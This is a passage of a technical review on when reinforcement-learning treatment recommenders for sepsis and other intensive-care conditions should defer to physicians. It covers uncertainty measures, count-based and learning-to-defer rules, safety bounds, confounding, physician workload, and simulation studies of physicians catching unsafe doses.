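Festor and colleagues first tested the formulas on small simulated grids. Epistemic uncertainty rose in the central square when they kept only 1% of the transitions from it. When a simulated wind pushed the agent towards a cliff 20% of the time, aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the wind mattered most.

They then applied the method to a version of the AI Clinician's problem with 752 states and 25 treatments, or 18,800 state-treatment pairs. High epistemic uncertainty appeared only in rarely visited states, and the most visited states mostly had low uncertainty.

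This is encouraging, but the comparison counted visits to each state, and overestimated Q-values often belong to rare doses in common states. The study was also a proof of concept. Festor and colleagues sketched a screen that shows a confidence score beside each recommendation, but they set no threshold for deferral and did not test whether the uncertain recommendations were worse than the others.

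The cardiovascular modelling study measured disagreement by training 25 networks on different random samples of the records. Its system combines the result with two other quantities to score each of nine treatments:

$$P(s,a)=\beta\,\text{softmax}(Q(s,a))+(1-\beta)\,G(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $G$ is the estimated probability that a clinician would give the treatment, $u$ is the epistemic uncertainty, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights the user chooses. Softmax rescales the Q-values so that they add up to 1. One treatment always has the highest score, so the system recommends something even if all nine treatments are highly uncertain. To make it defer, a builder would have to add an upper limit on $u$.

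Networks can also agree without good evidence. In the same study, treatments that included a vasopressor had lower average epistemic uncertainty than those without one, although clinicians give no vasopressor at most time steps in typical sepsis data. Networks with the same design may extrapolate in the same way. Counting the patients who received each dose is a more direct check of how much evidence the records hold.

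### Decision Points RL

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, built a method around such counts, called Decision Points RL. A dose $a$ qualifies in state $s$ only if

$$n(s,a)\ge N\quad\text{and}\quad \hat Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)\ge \hat V^{\pi_b}(s)$$

The first condition requires at least $N$ records of the dose in that state. The second requires the average return of the patients who received the dose, $\hat Q^{\pi_b}$, to be at least as high as the average return of all the clinicians' patients in that state, $\hat V^{\pi_b}$. If no dose meets both conditions, the system defers.

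Both values describe what happened when clinicians, whose policy is $\pi_b$, made all the later decisions. These values suit a system that often hands control back to clinicians, because a physician will probably make the next decision too. Using them also avoids taking a maximum over later Q-values, which would carry overestimates of rare doses back to earlier steps.

Sharma and colleagues describe two versions. The discrete version uses a table of states. Its decision points are the states in which at least one dose qualifies, and it plans across several of them. It treats the time between two decision points, when clinicians are in charge, as a single step of varying length. The continuous version finds past patients within a distance $r$ of the current one, averages their returns, and recommends the qualifying dose with the highest average, without planning further ahead.

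Using whole outcomes helps when a common dose leads to many rare states. Suppose 200 patients received a dose and then ended up in 100 different states, two patients in each. A method that penalises every rarely recorded state would rate the dose lower, even though there are 200 outcomes to judge it by. Sharma and colleagues simulated this situation, and such a method performed badly even with fairly large data sets.

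The second condition is weak, however, because it has no margin for chance. Suppose clinicians' patients survive 80% of the time, and a dose with 50 records has a true survival rate of 75%. In 26% of data sets, at least 40 of the 50 patients will survive and this inferior dose will qualify. A builder could require the lower end of the dose's confidence interval to exceed the clinicians' average, but the policy would then defer more often.

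### The hypotension experiment

Sharma and colleagues tested the continuous version on intensive-care patients who had at least seven mean arterial pressure readings below 65 mmHg in their first 72 hours. They combined four levels of fluid with four of vasopressor, giving 16 possible treatments. They used 500 stays for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

With $N=50$ and $r=10$, the policy deferred more than 95% of the time. The evaluation stays averaged 58 decisions each, so the system would have made fewer than three recommendations per patient. Sharma and colleagues see this as an advantage because a physician can review a few proposed changes much faster than a complete treatment plan.

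The paper compares four methods, and only Decision Points RL produced a policy with a higher estimated value than the clinicians' own. The paper cautions that the estimates behind this result are probably inaccurate for some kinds of patient.

The count of 50 may also overstate the evidence. The theory uses only the first matching record from each patient, but Sharma and colleagues included every matching record to make the averages more stable. With about 58 decisions per stay, a single patient whose condition barely changed could supply most of the 50 records, so a builder should count patients instead.

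Whether 95% is too much deferral depends on what a deferral is worth. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) assigns each abstention the value of a random guess plus a small bonus. In intensive care, that would undervalue the physician's decision. If two doses are worth 60 and 20, a random guess is worth 40, or 45 with a bonus of 5. A physician who picks the better dose nine times in ten achieves 56 on average. A system whose own choice has an expected value of 50 would not defer, because 50 is more than 45, even though the physician would do better.

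### What the safety guarantee permits

Sharma and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse than clinicians the discrete version can be. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in value is no more than

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{C}{\delta}}$$

$C$ is the number of state-dose pairs with at least $N$ records, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so every policy has a value between 0 and $V_{\max}$.

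With $N=50$, 200 such pairs, a 5% chance of error and a discount factor of 0.9, the permitted loss is $10\times\sqrt{8.29/50}\approx 4.1$ times $V_{\max}$, where 8.29 is the logarithm of 200/0.05. No policy can lose more than $V_{\max}$, so every policy would satisfy the guarantee, including one under which every patient died. The last line of the published proof has $2N$ in place of $N$, which would lower the figure to 2.9, but the preceding step supports $N$.

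More records help slowly. The table keeps the number of pairs at 200 and shows the permitted loss as a multiple of $V_{\max}$:

| Records required per pair | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.1 | 41 |
| 830 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 83,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

At the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99, each pair would need about 83,000 records before the guarantee excluded anything, but the training set had 17,083 admissions in total.

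Sharma and colleagues' limit is tighter than earlier ones, as they say. The limit for SPIBB, an older count-based method, grows with the total number of states and treatments. With 750 states, 25 treatments and otherwise the same settings, its main term is about 185 times $V_{\max}$. But a multiple of 4.1 is no more useful to a hospital than one of 185, and a developer who cites "safe policy improvement" should have to report the value of the limit for the actual data.

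### Who counts as a similar patient

Counting the records of similar patients requires a rule for which patients are similar. When the policy uses a table of states, the clustering algorithm sets this rule. It assigns even a very unusual patient to the nearest cluster, which may hold hundreds of records, in which case the count alone would not trigger deferral. The system should therefore also check how far the patient is from the centre of the cluster.

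For the hypotension data, Sharma and colleagues used a weighted distance over 29 features. Lactate, urine output, mean blood pressure, level of consciousness and recent drug doses have a weight of 15, while creatinine, a measure of kidney function, has a weight of 3. To see the effect, suppose each weight multiplies the squared difference between two patients, measured in standard deviations:

| Difference between two patients | Distance | Similar at a radius of 10? |
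|---|---|---|
| Lactate, 2 standard deviations | 7.7 | Yes |
| Lactate and mean blood pressure, 2 each | 11.0 | No |
| Creatinine, 5 standard deviations | 8.7 | Yes |

On this reading, a patient with healthy kidneys and one with severe kidney failure could count as similar. The 29 features also leave out age, diagnosis and any decision to limit treatment.

A larger radius includes more neighbours and so leads to fewer deferrals, but the extra neighbours are less comparable. The guarantee for the continuous version adds three times the largest difference in true value between neighbours to account for this, but nobody can calculate that difference from the records. A more practical check is to show physicians a sample of patients with their supposed neighbours and ask whether they would treat each patient and the neighbours alike.

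### Detecting unfamiliar patients and treatments

A system can learn the boundary of its data instead of counting neighbours. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a "guardian" on 18,923 sepsis stays to classify each combination of patient state and dose as inside or outside the range of the records.

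Yan and colleagues include the patient's state because a series of ordinary doses can lead to a condition that the records hardly cover. Penalties on rare doses, such as the conservative penalty that Kaushik and colleagues used, do not prevent this. During training, the guardian limits how often a policy may leave the familiar range. Adding it raised one algorithm's rate of agreement with clinicians from almost zero to 55%.

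The guardian operates only during training. Yan and colleagues prove that the resulting policy will probably keep a patient within the familiar range for a set number of steps, but this guarantee does not help a patient who is outside the range on arrival. They describe real-time correction as infeasible in medicine. However, a system that only advises would not need to correct anything. It could run the same classifier on each new patient and defer to the clinician when the patient is classified as outside the range.

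Another technique, conformal prediction, uses held-out cases to set a cut-off with a known error rate. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, applied it to 343 combinations of ventilator settings, using records from 29,270 patients. Part of their model estimates how likely clinicians are to choose each combination. The researchers set a cut-off on this probability so that about 85% of the combinations clinicians had chosen for the held-out patients passed.

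Suppose the cut-off is 4%. The system discards every combination with a lower probability and recommends the one with the highest Q-value among the rest. If none reaches 4%, it recommends the one with the highest Q-value among all 343. This could happen when the model cannot predict well what a clinician would do, since each combination would have a probability of only 0.3% if all were equally likely. The filter therefore has no effect in the cases where it is most needed. Replacing this fallback with a deferral would take one line of code, but Eghbali and colleagues do not say how often the fallback occurred, so the effect of the change on physicians' workload is unknown.

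The 85% figure means that the clinician's own choice passes the filter for about 85% of decisions, on average, in patients like those in the held-out set. It does not measure how many of the recommended settings are safe, and it may not hold at another hospital.

### Why many records do not cure confounding

All these triggers depend on plentiful data being trustworthy. In the earlier example of confounding by severity, where one state mixed patients with and without shock, 63 of 100 patients survived on a high vasopressor dose and 85 of 100 on none. Both treatments have enough patients to pass the $N=50$ threshold in Decision Points RL. The average value in the state is 48, compared with 26 for the high dose and 70 for no vasopressor, so the system would recommend no vasopressor without deferring, even though patients in shock need the drug.

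The 95% confidence interval for the difference in survival runs from −34 to −10 percentage points, which wrongly suggests that the high dose is harmful. A hundred times as many records would only narrow the interval to between −23 and −21.

Epistemic uncertainty would also be low here. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians could concentrate on the patients for whom the model is most uncertain and leave those for whom it is highly confident "under the care" of the AI. That would be unsafe in a state like this one, where the model is confident and wrong.

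Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, treat hidden confounding as a separate source of uncertainty that "does not diminish with sample size". They propose deferring when clinicians nearly always give similar patients the same treatment, because that leaves little to compare it with. They also propose deferring when the estimated range for the treatment's effect includes zero after it is widened to allow for a chosen amount of hidden confounding.

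They tried the framework on patients with heart failure and a new kidney injury, whose physicians had to choose between reducing the dose of a diuretic (a drug that removes fluid) and keeping or raising it. Patients were eligible for a recommendation if the estimated probability of keeping or raising the dose was between 0.21 and 0.90. In the test set, 461 of 530 stays met this condition, so the condition alone would cause deferral in the other 13%.

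In the shock example, the system would defer if the allowance widened the interval from (−34, −10) to, say, (−46, +2). The records cannot show how large the allowance should be, so it has to come from knowledge of how clinicians decide. Gutman and colleagues spent months talking with physicians and visited the wards to learn what influenced the decision. They also recommend studying a single decision with few options, which is very different from choosing among 25 treatments every four hours.

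Unlabelled moves to comfort care are another hidden confounder, and a policy can learn from them to undertreat the sickest patients. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested for this by replacing test patients' lactate readings with 15 levels from low to very high and leaving everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for more support as shock worsens, but a network trained to imitate clinicians reduced its combined dose of fluid and vasopressor as lactate rose, by about 15% at moderate to high levels. A second network, which was trained differently and did not receive past doses as an input, increased the dose by about 10%. The first network did better on the usual measures, predicting clinicians' doses far more accurately and having a slightly higher estimated value (65.3 against 63.4).

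Ren and Liao attribute the falling dose to comfort care, but they did not identify which patients had received it. Changing lactate alone can create combinations of readings that rarely occur in real patients, so part of the policy's response may be extrapolation. The test is still easy to run, and it can expose a policy that responds in the wrong direction even where the counts are high. A builder can run it before relying on any count-based trigger.

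### The rule applied to the invented patient

Suppose the records contain 240 patients similar to the woman with a SOFA score of 9, and 142 of them survived. With +100 for survival, −100 for death and no discounting, the clinicians' average value is 18. Holding her fluid dose fixed, the records show the following:

| Vasopressor level | Patients | Survivors | Estimated value | At least 50 patients? | At or above average? |
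|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 27 | 20 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 120 | 67 | 12 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 44 | 27 | 23 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 31 | 21 | 35 | No | Yes |

The recommended jump to level 5 has the highest estimated value but only 31 records. Level 3 has 120 records but a below-average value. No level has both enough records and a high enough value, so the system defers and the physician chooses the dose.

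The outcome depends heavily on $N$. Sharma and colleagues also tried values of 10 and 30 on the hypotension data, and with $N=30$ the system would recommend level 5 from the same table. If two more of the 31 patients had died, level 5's estimated value would have dropped from 35 to 23, about the same as level 4's.

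## Deferring when the clinician is expected to do better

A shortage of similar patients makes a policy's recommendation doubtful, but it does not show that a physician would choose a better dose, since physicians may find the same patients just as hard to treat. Learning-to-defer methods compare the policy's expected performance with the physician's and hand over the decision when the physician is likely to do better.

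### Deferring one decision at a time

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) developed the idea in *Predict Responsibly* from rejection learning, in which a model can decline to answer at a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty implies that the human who takes over is equally good at every case, so they replaced it with the human's expected error on the case at hand. Suppose a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

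Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best rule for classification. If $x$ is the case, $Y$ the correct label and $M$ the human's answer, the system should defer when

$$P(M=Y\mid x)\ \ge\ \max_y P(Y=y\mid x)$$

For example, if the model's most likely label for an X-ray is pneumonia, with 70% probability, and radiologists label 80% of similar X-rays correctly, the radiologist should decide. Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that training can focus on the cases that humans get wrong. This improves the combined accuracy of the classifier and humans, but it can leave the classifier inaccurate on the cases it defers, which is dangerous if no physician is available.

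The rule needs a correct label for each case, and a vasopressor dose has none. It also treats cases as independent. A dose of noradrenaline changes the same patient's state at the next decision, whereas deferring on one X-ray does not change the next patient's lungs. A rule based only on the next result can leave the policy in charge while harm builds up over several steps, and bring in the physician only after the blood pressure has collapsed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off for software agents. Waiting may show whether help is needed, but it risks an irreversible step, after which help is less useful.

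### Sequential Learning-to-Defer

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, extended deferral to series of decisions. They have in mind a hospital that receives a policy trained elsewhere and may not be allowed to retrain it. The hospital uses records of its own clinicians' treatment to learn when that policy should hand over. Their method, Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD), works as follows:

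1. Fit a model of the patient's course to the local records, separately for each time step. The result is a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible model in light of the data.
2. Draw $K$ models from the posterior. Joshi and colleagues drew 200.
3. Start at the last time step and work backwards. For every state, use each sampled model to calculate the value of giving the policy's treatment now (waiting) and of giving the clinicians' treatment now (deferring). Both calculations assume that the system can still defer at later steps.
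4. Subtract a cost $c$ from the value of deferring, because physicians' time is limited.
5. Defer if the share of models that still favour deferring exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

In symbols, the system defers in state $s$ at time $t$ if

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[V_k^{\text{wait}}(s,t)<V_k^{\text{defer}}(s,t)-c\big]>\tau$$

The clinician takes over for one step, and then the system checks again. With a table of states, the system can do all the calculations in advance and look up the answer at the bedside.

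### A two-step example

A hypothetical patient has two dosing decisions left, four hours apart. The reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, and $c$ is 5. No patient dies in the first four hours under either treatment, but some become fragile.

| | Policy treats | Clinician treats |
|---|---|---|
| First decision: chance of becoming fragile | 50% | 20% |
| Second decision, stable patient: survival | 90% (value 80) | 90% (value 80) |
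| Second decision, fragile patient: survival | 40% (value −20) | 60% (value 20) |

A one-step rule compares only the rewards in the next four hours. These are zero under both treatments, so deferring appears to bring only a penalty of 5. The rule therefore does not defer at first, but defers four hours later for the half of patients who have become fragile.

SLTD begins with the second decision. For a stable patient, deferring is worth 80 − 5 = 75, less than the policy's 80, so the policy keeps control. For a fragile patient, deferring is worth 20 − 5 = 15, more than the policy's −20, so the clinician takes over.

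Given those later choices, waiting at the first decision is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68, or 63 after the penalty for deferring, so SLTD defers immediately. Survival is 84%, compared with 75% under the one-step rule and 65% if the policy makes both decisions.

That calculation uses a single model. Suppose few patients in the records received the policy's dose, so that five sampled models disagree about how many it makes fragile:

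| Chance of becoming fragile after the policy's dose | Value of waiting | Value of deferring, less cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 71 | 63 | Wait |
| 25% | 65 | 63 | Wait |
| 40% | 56 | 63 | Defer |
| 50% | 50 | 63 | Defer |
| 70% | 38 | 63 | Defer |

Three of the five models favour deferring, a share of 0.6. The system therefore defers at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

The share of models that predict a benefit from deferring does not reflect the size of that benefit. If 30% of models predicted a gain of 60 points from deferring and the rest predicted a loss of 2, the average gain would be 16.6 points, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would not defer. A builder can prevent this by having the system also defer when the average predicted gain is large.

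The published equations also appear to subtract $c$ only for the deferral under consideration, not for later ones. In the example, 50% of patients have a later deferral if the policy waits, compared with 20% if it defers now. Subtracting $c$ for those deferrals too would take 2.5 points off waiting and 1 point off deferring now, which slightly strengthens the case for deferring early.

### Results in four tests

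Joshi and colleagues tested SLTD on a synthetic task, a diabetes simulator and two HIV treatment problems. None of the tests used intensive-care data, and the "expert" was always a model or a treatment guideline rather than a physician deciding about a patient. The table gives the average total reward, with the share of decisions deferred in brackets.

| Test | SLTD | One-step version of SLTD | Expert alone | Policy alone |
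|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8.03 (51%) | 5.58 (100%) | 5.49 | −1.80 |
| Diabetes | 36.93 (40%) | 36.82 (41%) | 34.24 | 13.20 |
| HIV, case 1 | 14.79 (34%) | 9.67 (53%) | 14.12 | 5.84 |
| HIV, case 2 | 8.75 (46%) | 4.59 (34%) | 5.63 | 3.29 |

The synthetic task has eight states and two treatments, and each run lasts 15 steps. The reward is −5 for each step in one bad state and 1 for each step in any other state. In three of the states that come before the bad state, the policy tends to pick the treatment more likely to lead to it. If each run collects 15 rewards, the scores correspond to an average of about 1.2 steps in the bad state under SLTD, 1.6 under the expert and 2.8 under the policy. SLTD can outscore both because neither the expert nor the policy is best in every state.

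The one-step version scored best when it deferred every decision, which amounts to using the expert alone. When deferral carried no penalty, plots of its behaviour showed that it deferred only in the bad state, after the harm had happened, whereas SLTD deferred in the three states before the bad state.

In the diabetes simulator, looking further ahead made almost no difference, because insulin affects blood sugar quickly. The simulator modeled adolescent patients for 24 hours in 15-minute steps and gradually changed each patient's physiology into another's. The expert was a second learned policy, trained on the changing patients, that sometimes chose actions at random.

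The HIV tests used records from 32,960 patients, with four to six months between decisions. In case 1, the expert was a second-line drug regimen from medical guidelines, and in case 2, it was a regimen that clinical collaborators supplied. SLTD's lead over the expert in case 1 is within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues calculated the HIV values in a model fitted to the records, since nobody knows how patients would have fared under a different treatment. They acknowledge that errors in that model could bias the results.

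Both one-off methods, adapted for comparison, scored worse than never deferring in HIV case 1 (3.33 for Madras and 3.82 for Mozannar). In the diabetes simulator, the Mozannar version did badly, at −15.2, but the Madras version reached 35.4 and deferred less often than SLTD. One-off deferral can therefore work well where the effects of treatment appear quickly.

Sampling many models helped most in the HIV tests. With one sampled model instead of 200, the score fell from 14.8 to 9.3 in case 1 and from 8.8 to 6.5 in case 2, but hardly changed in the synthetic task. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to greater epistemic uncertainty in the HIV data. In the sample runs they analysed from the other two tasks, this uncertainty made up only about 1% of the variance in outcome when SLTD first deferred. A trigger based on epistemic uncertainty alone would probably not have fired in those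 runs, even though the expert was the better choice.

All these scores come from the best of many settings. For SLTD, the researchers tried 66 combinations of 11 costs and six thresholds and reported the best. In the synthetic and diabetes tasks, they could measure performance exactly by running the simulator. An intensive-care unit has no such simulator, so it would have to choose $c$ and $\tau$ from estimates and could expect a smaller benefit.

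### Moving the method to sepsis

SLTD depends on a model that predicts how a patient will respond to different treatments. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) found that information about clinicians' treatments barely improved predictions of how sepsis would progress. If a model's predictions hardly change with treatment, the values of waiting and deferring will be nearly equal. Even a small penalty for deferring would then stop the system from doing so, and without a penalty, small errors in the model could determine who treats the patient.

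The records may also be too few to model changes over time. Patients with sepsis can respond differently on the third day than in the first hours, and SLTD allows for this by fitting a separate model to each time step. In HIV case 2, a version that used the same model throughout scored 4.3 instead of 8.8. But with the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 treatments, a 72-hour stay divided into 18 steps has 337,500 combinations of state, treatment and time. The 17,083 admissions in its training data would provide fewer than one record per combination on average, even if they all lasted 72 hours. A developer would need to use far fewer states or pool neighbouring time steps.

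Separate models for each hour of a stay do not capture changes from year to year, such as a new guideline or a different mix of patients. The hospital has to refit the models on recent records to capture these changes.

Confounding by severity can make SLTD keep control when it should defer. In the earlier example, where one state includes patients with and without shock, 74% of patients survived under the clinicians, while a policy that never gives a vasopressor appears to achieve 85% survival. The policy would do better than the clinicians in almost every sampled model, although its actual survival rate would be only 65%.

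The method also bases its estimate on an average clinician. Clinicians interviewed for *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* said that fluid decisions in sepsis depend heavily on the individual clinician, and several described an approach of their own that colleagues might not share. They considered starting fluids, vasopressors and antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis to be largely a matter of protocol. The expected benefit of deferring is therefore less certain for decisions about fluid volume than for the decision to start treatment.

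In a true dead-end, the clinician and the policy have the same value, so SLTD will not defer if $c$ is above zero. A hospital that wants a physician to see these patients needs a separate alert.

### Setting the cost and threshold when physicians are scarce

The cost $c$ is in the same units as the reward, so setting it means weighing physicians' time against patients' lives. On a reward scale from −100 to +100, one percentage point of survival is worth 2 points. With a cost of 5, the system would keep control even if a handover would save one more patient in 50. With a cost of 0.2, it would defer whenever a handover would save more than one extra patient in 1,000. Joshi and colleagues advise a smaller cost in critical care than in chronic care, and leave the choice to clinicians who know the risks.

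Raising the threshold also reduces the number of deferrals, but it removes the wrong ones. When records are sparse, the sampled models tend to disagree, and the share predicting a better outcome under the clinician is often near one half. A threshold of 0.7 would leave the policy to treat many of the patients with the least data. The best thresholds for SLTD in the four tests were 0.2 and 0.4. A unit that has to cut deferrals should therefore raise $c$ before $\tau$, because raising $c$ removes the deferrals with the smallest expected benefit.

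A unit with 20 patients, each needing a dosing decision every four hours, has 120 decisions a day. If the system deferred 51% of them, as in the synthetic task, physicians would receive about 61 a day, or one every 24 minutes. Physicians already make all 120 decisions, so this would not add dosing work, but the system would determine when they are interrupted.

A fixed cost cannot reflect how busy those physicians are. A handover that takes two minutes on a quiet afternoon may have to wait an hour during a resuscitation. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) criticises earlier work for neglecting limited human capacity, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lets the cost of deferral vary with the state of the system. In an intensive-care unit, $c$ could rise with the number of handovers already waiting.

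Another approach sets a maximum number of cases for each reviewer. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) did this in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assigning cases to minimise the total cost of errors. In simulated fraud detection with teams of nine synthetic analysts, their method lowered this cost by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. A hard maximum is riskier in intensive care, because once physicians reach it, the system would issue doses that it would otherwise have handed over to them. Handovers triggered by a fixed safety limit, such as one on blood pressure, should not count towards the maximum.

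Physicians also tire. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated experts whose accuracy falls as they handle more cases. On a set of everyday photographs, the classifier was right 65% of the time. The simulated experts peaked at 80% to 100% but could eventually drop to 40% to 50%, making the classifier more accurate. Each deferral therefore leaves the expert with less attention for later cases. Zhang and colleagues set upper and lower limits on the share of deferred cases, and training adjusts the penalty for deferring, rather than keeping it fixed, until the system stays within those limits.

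*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their method tracks an expert's recent right and wrong answers and defers less when accuracy falls. No such record exists for drug doses, because nobody learns within hours whether a dose was correct. A deferral rule could use the physician's hours on duty or number of patients instead, but a tired physician may still choose better doses than a policy that relies on a wrong estimate of the patient's condition.

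If several patients need a clinician at the same time, the system should rank them by expected gain, not by the share of models that predict the clinician will do better. Suppose 95% of models predict this for one patient, with an average gain of 4 points, and 60% predict it for another, with an average gain of 30. The clinician should see the second patient first.

### Decisions that matter most

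A unit can also save physicians' time by calling them only for decisions that are critical in the reinforcement-learning sense, meaning that much depends on the choice of treatment. *To Reduce Healthcare Workload* (Ju, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used deep reinforcement learning to identify critical moments in the progression of sepsis.

*Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) describes a rule for finding critical decisions in tutoring software. The rule compares two policies, one trained to maximize the usual rewards and one trained to minimize them by reversing their sign. A decision is critical if the two policies choose opposite actions and the gap between the actions' Q-values exceeds a threshold for both policies. The threshold is the median gap in the training data, so at most about half of the decisions in that data can be critical.

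In the main version of this rule, the learned policy makes the critical decisions and the expert policy makes the rest. A hospital that wants physicians to make the critical decisions needs the reverse, which the tutoring study included as a variation. Because a system that "identifies critical decisions" could assign them to either one, readers should check who makes them.

Critical decisions are not always the ones where a clinician would do better. Two hypothetical patients show the difference:

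| | Best dose | Worst dose | Policy's dose | Clinician's dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 80 | −40 | 80 | 78 |
| Patient B | 50 | 20 | 22 | 48 |

The dosing decision is more critical for patient A, with 120 points between the best and worst doses, but handing it to the physician would lose 2 points. For patient B the gap is only 30 points, but a handover would gain 26. A rule based on criticality would call the physician for patient A first, while SLTD would call the physician for patient B.

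These numbers hold only if the Q-values are right. If the Q-value of the policy's dose for patient A is too high, the true loss could be as much as 120 points, and a physician might catch the error. It is therefore reasonable to defer for patient B because the clinician is likely to do better, and to have a physician check patient A's dose because a mistake there would be so serious.

### The comparison for the invented patient

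Suppose a hospital draws 100 models for the woman with a SOFA score of 9, with $c$ set at 1. The models' estimates for the jump to the highest noradrenaline level vary widely, because only 31 similar patients in the records received that level. In 70 of the 100 models, the physician's choice of dose has a higher value than the policy's, even after subtracting $c$. That share, 0.70, is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system defers to the physician and repeats the comparison four hours later.

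A new draw of 100 models would probably give the same decision, since the 95% margin of error on the share is about nine percentage points. The choice of cost matters more. If the physician's advantage after the cost is less than 2 points in 25 of the 70 models, raising $c$ from 1 to 3 would leave deferring better in only 45. Increasing the cost of a physician's attention by the equivalent of one percentage point of survival would therefore make the system recommend the fivefold increase.

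## Handing the decision to the physician at the bedside

If a system fails to defer when it should, as the last rule did once the penalty for deferring rose, the patient's safety depends on a physician noticing the bad dose and overriding it. Researchers at Imperial College London, where the AI Clinician originated, have measured how often physicians do so.

### The Imperial College simulation

In the 2025 experiment, Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, making 228 trials. The physician prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and could then change the prescription. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommended dose if it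 were being given automatically.

The researchers invented the recommendations themselves. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

| After seeing the recommendation | Unsafe (76 trials) | Safe (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop it | 83% | 29% |
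| Physician asked for a second opinion | 57% | 36% |

Festor and colleagues also give a figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations, which adds the physicians who would not have stopped the dose but asked for senior help. This figure is not comparable with the 29% for safe recommendations, which leaves out requests for help. Some of the requests may also have had nothing to do with the unsafe dose, since physicians asked for help in 40% of trials before they had seen any recommendation. A builder should therefore plan around the 83%, which counts only the physicians who would have stopped the dose.

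Experience made little difference to the stop rate, which was 79% for physicians with less than five years in intensive care and 83% for the rest. The less experienced group asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for the more experienced group. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

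A physician can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Physicians changed their own vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. The larger change equals the full width of level 2 on the AI Clinician's grid.

In an earlier experiment in 2023, Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors short cases on a computer. Some cases came with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI dose, and some with an AI dose and a list of the measurements that had contributed most to it. The AI dose shifted prescriptions by 90 mL of fluid per hour and 0.05 µg/kg/min of vasopressor compared with no advice. Adding the list hardly changed the shifts, which were 85 mL per hour and 0.05 µg/kg/min. The other doctors' doses produced slightly smaller shifts than the AI dose, but the difference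 could have been due to chance.

### Where the physicians looked

To find out whether explanations might still help physicians recognise a bad dose, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the gaze of the 19 physicians in the simulation whose eye-tracking glasses worked, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. Beside each recommendation, the screen showed four explanations: how much better the dose's Q-value was than those of the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most influential measurements, and the three most influential training cases.

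Physicians made an average of 962 eye fixations on the AI screen in unsafe scenarios and 704 in safe ones. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, a difference too small to establish with 19 people. Festor and colleagues also report that physicians did not look back at the monitor or the chart more often after an unsafe recommendation.

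Each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so they could not have exposed the error. These results therefore do not show that explanations are useless. The physicians still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and the ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at them. Asking physicians whether they like an explanation will not show a hospital whether it helps them catch bad doses.

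### What the stop rates mean when errors are rare

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe. A policy that bad would never reach a ward, and the lower the share of unsafe doses, the more of the physicians' stops will concern safe ones. The table applies the simulation's stop rates to 1,000 recommendations:

| Share unsafe | Unsafe, stopped | Unsafe, let through | Safe, stopped | Share of stops that concern an unsafe dose |
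|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (as in the simulation) | 276 | 57 | 193 | 59% |
| 5% | 41 | 9 | 275 | 13% |
| 2% | 17 | 3 | 284 | 6% |

After retraining with penalties, the AI Clinician made hazardous choices at 1.9% of decision points, which is close to the rate in the last row. In the 5% row, eight or nine unsafe doses reach patients, and about seven in eight of the stopped doses are safe.

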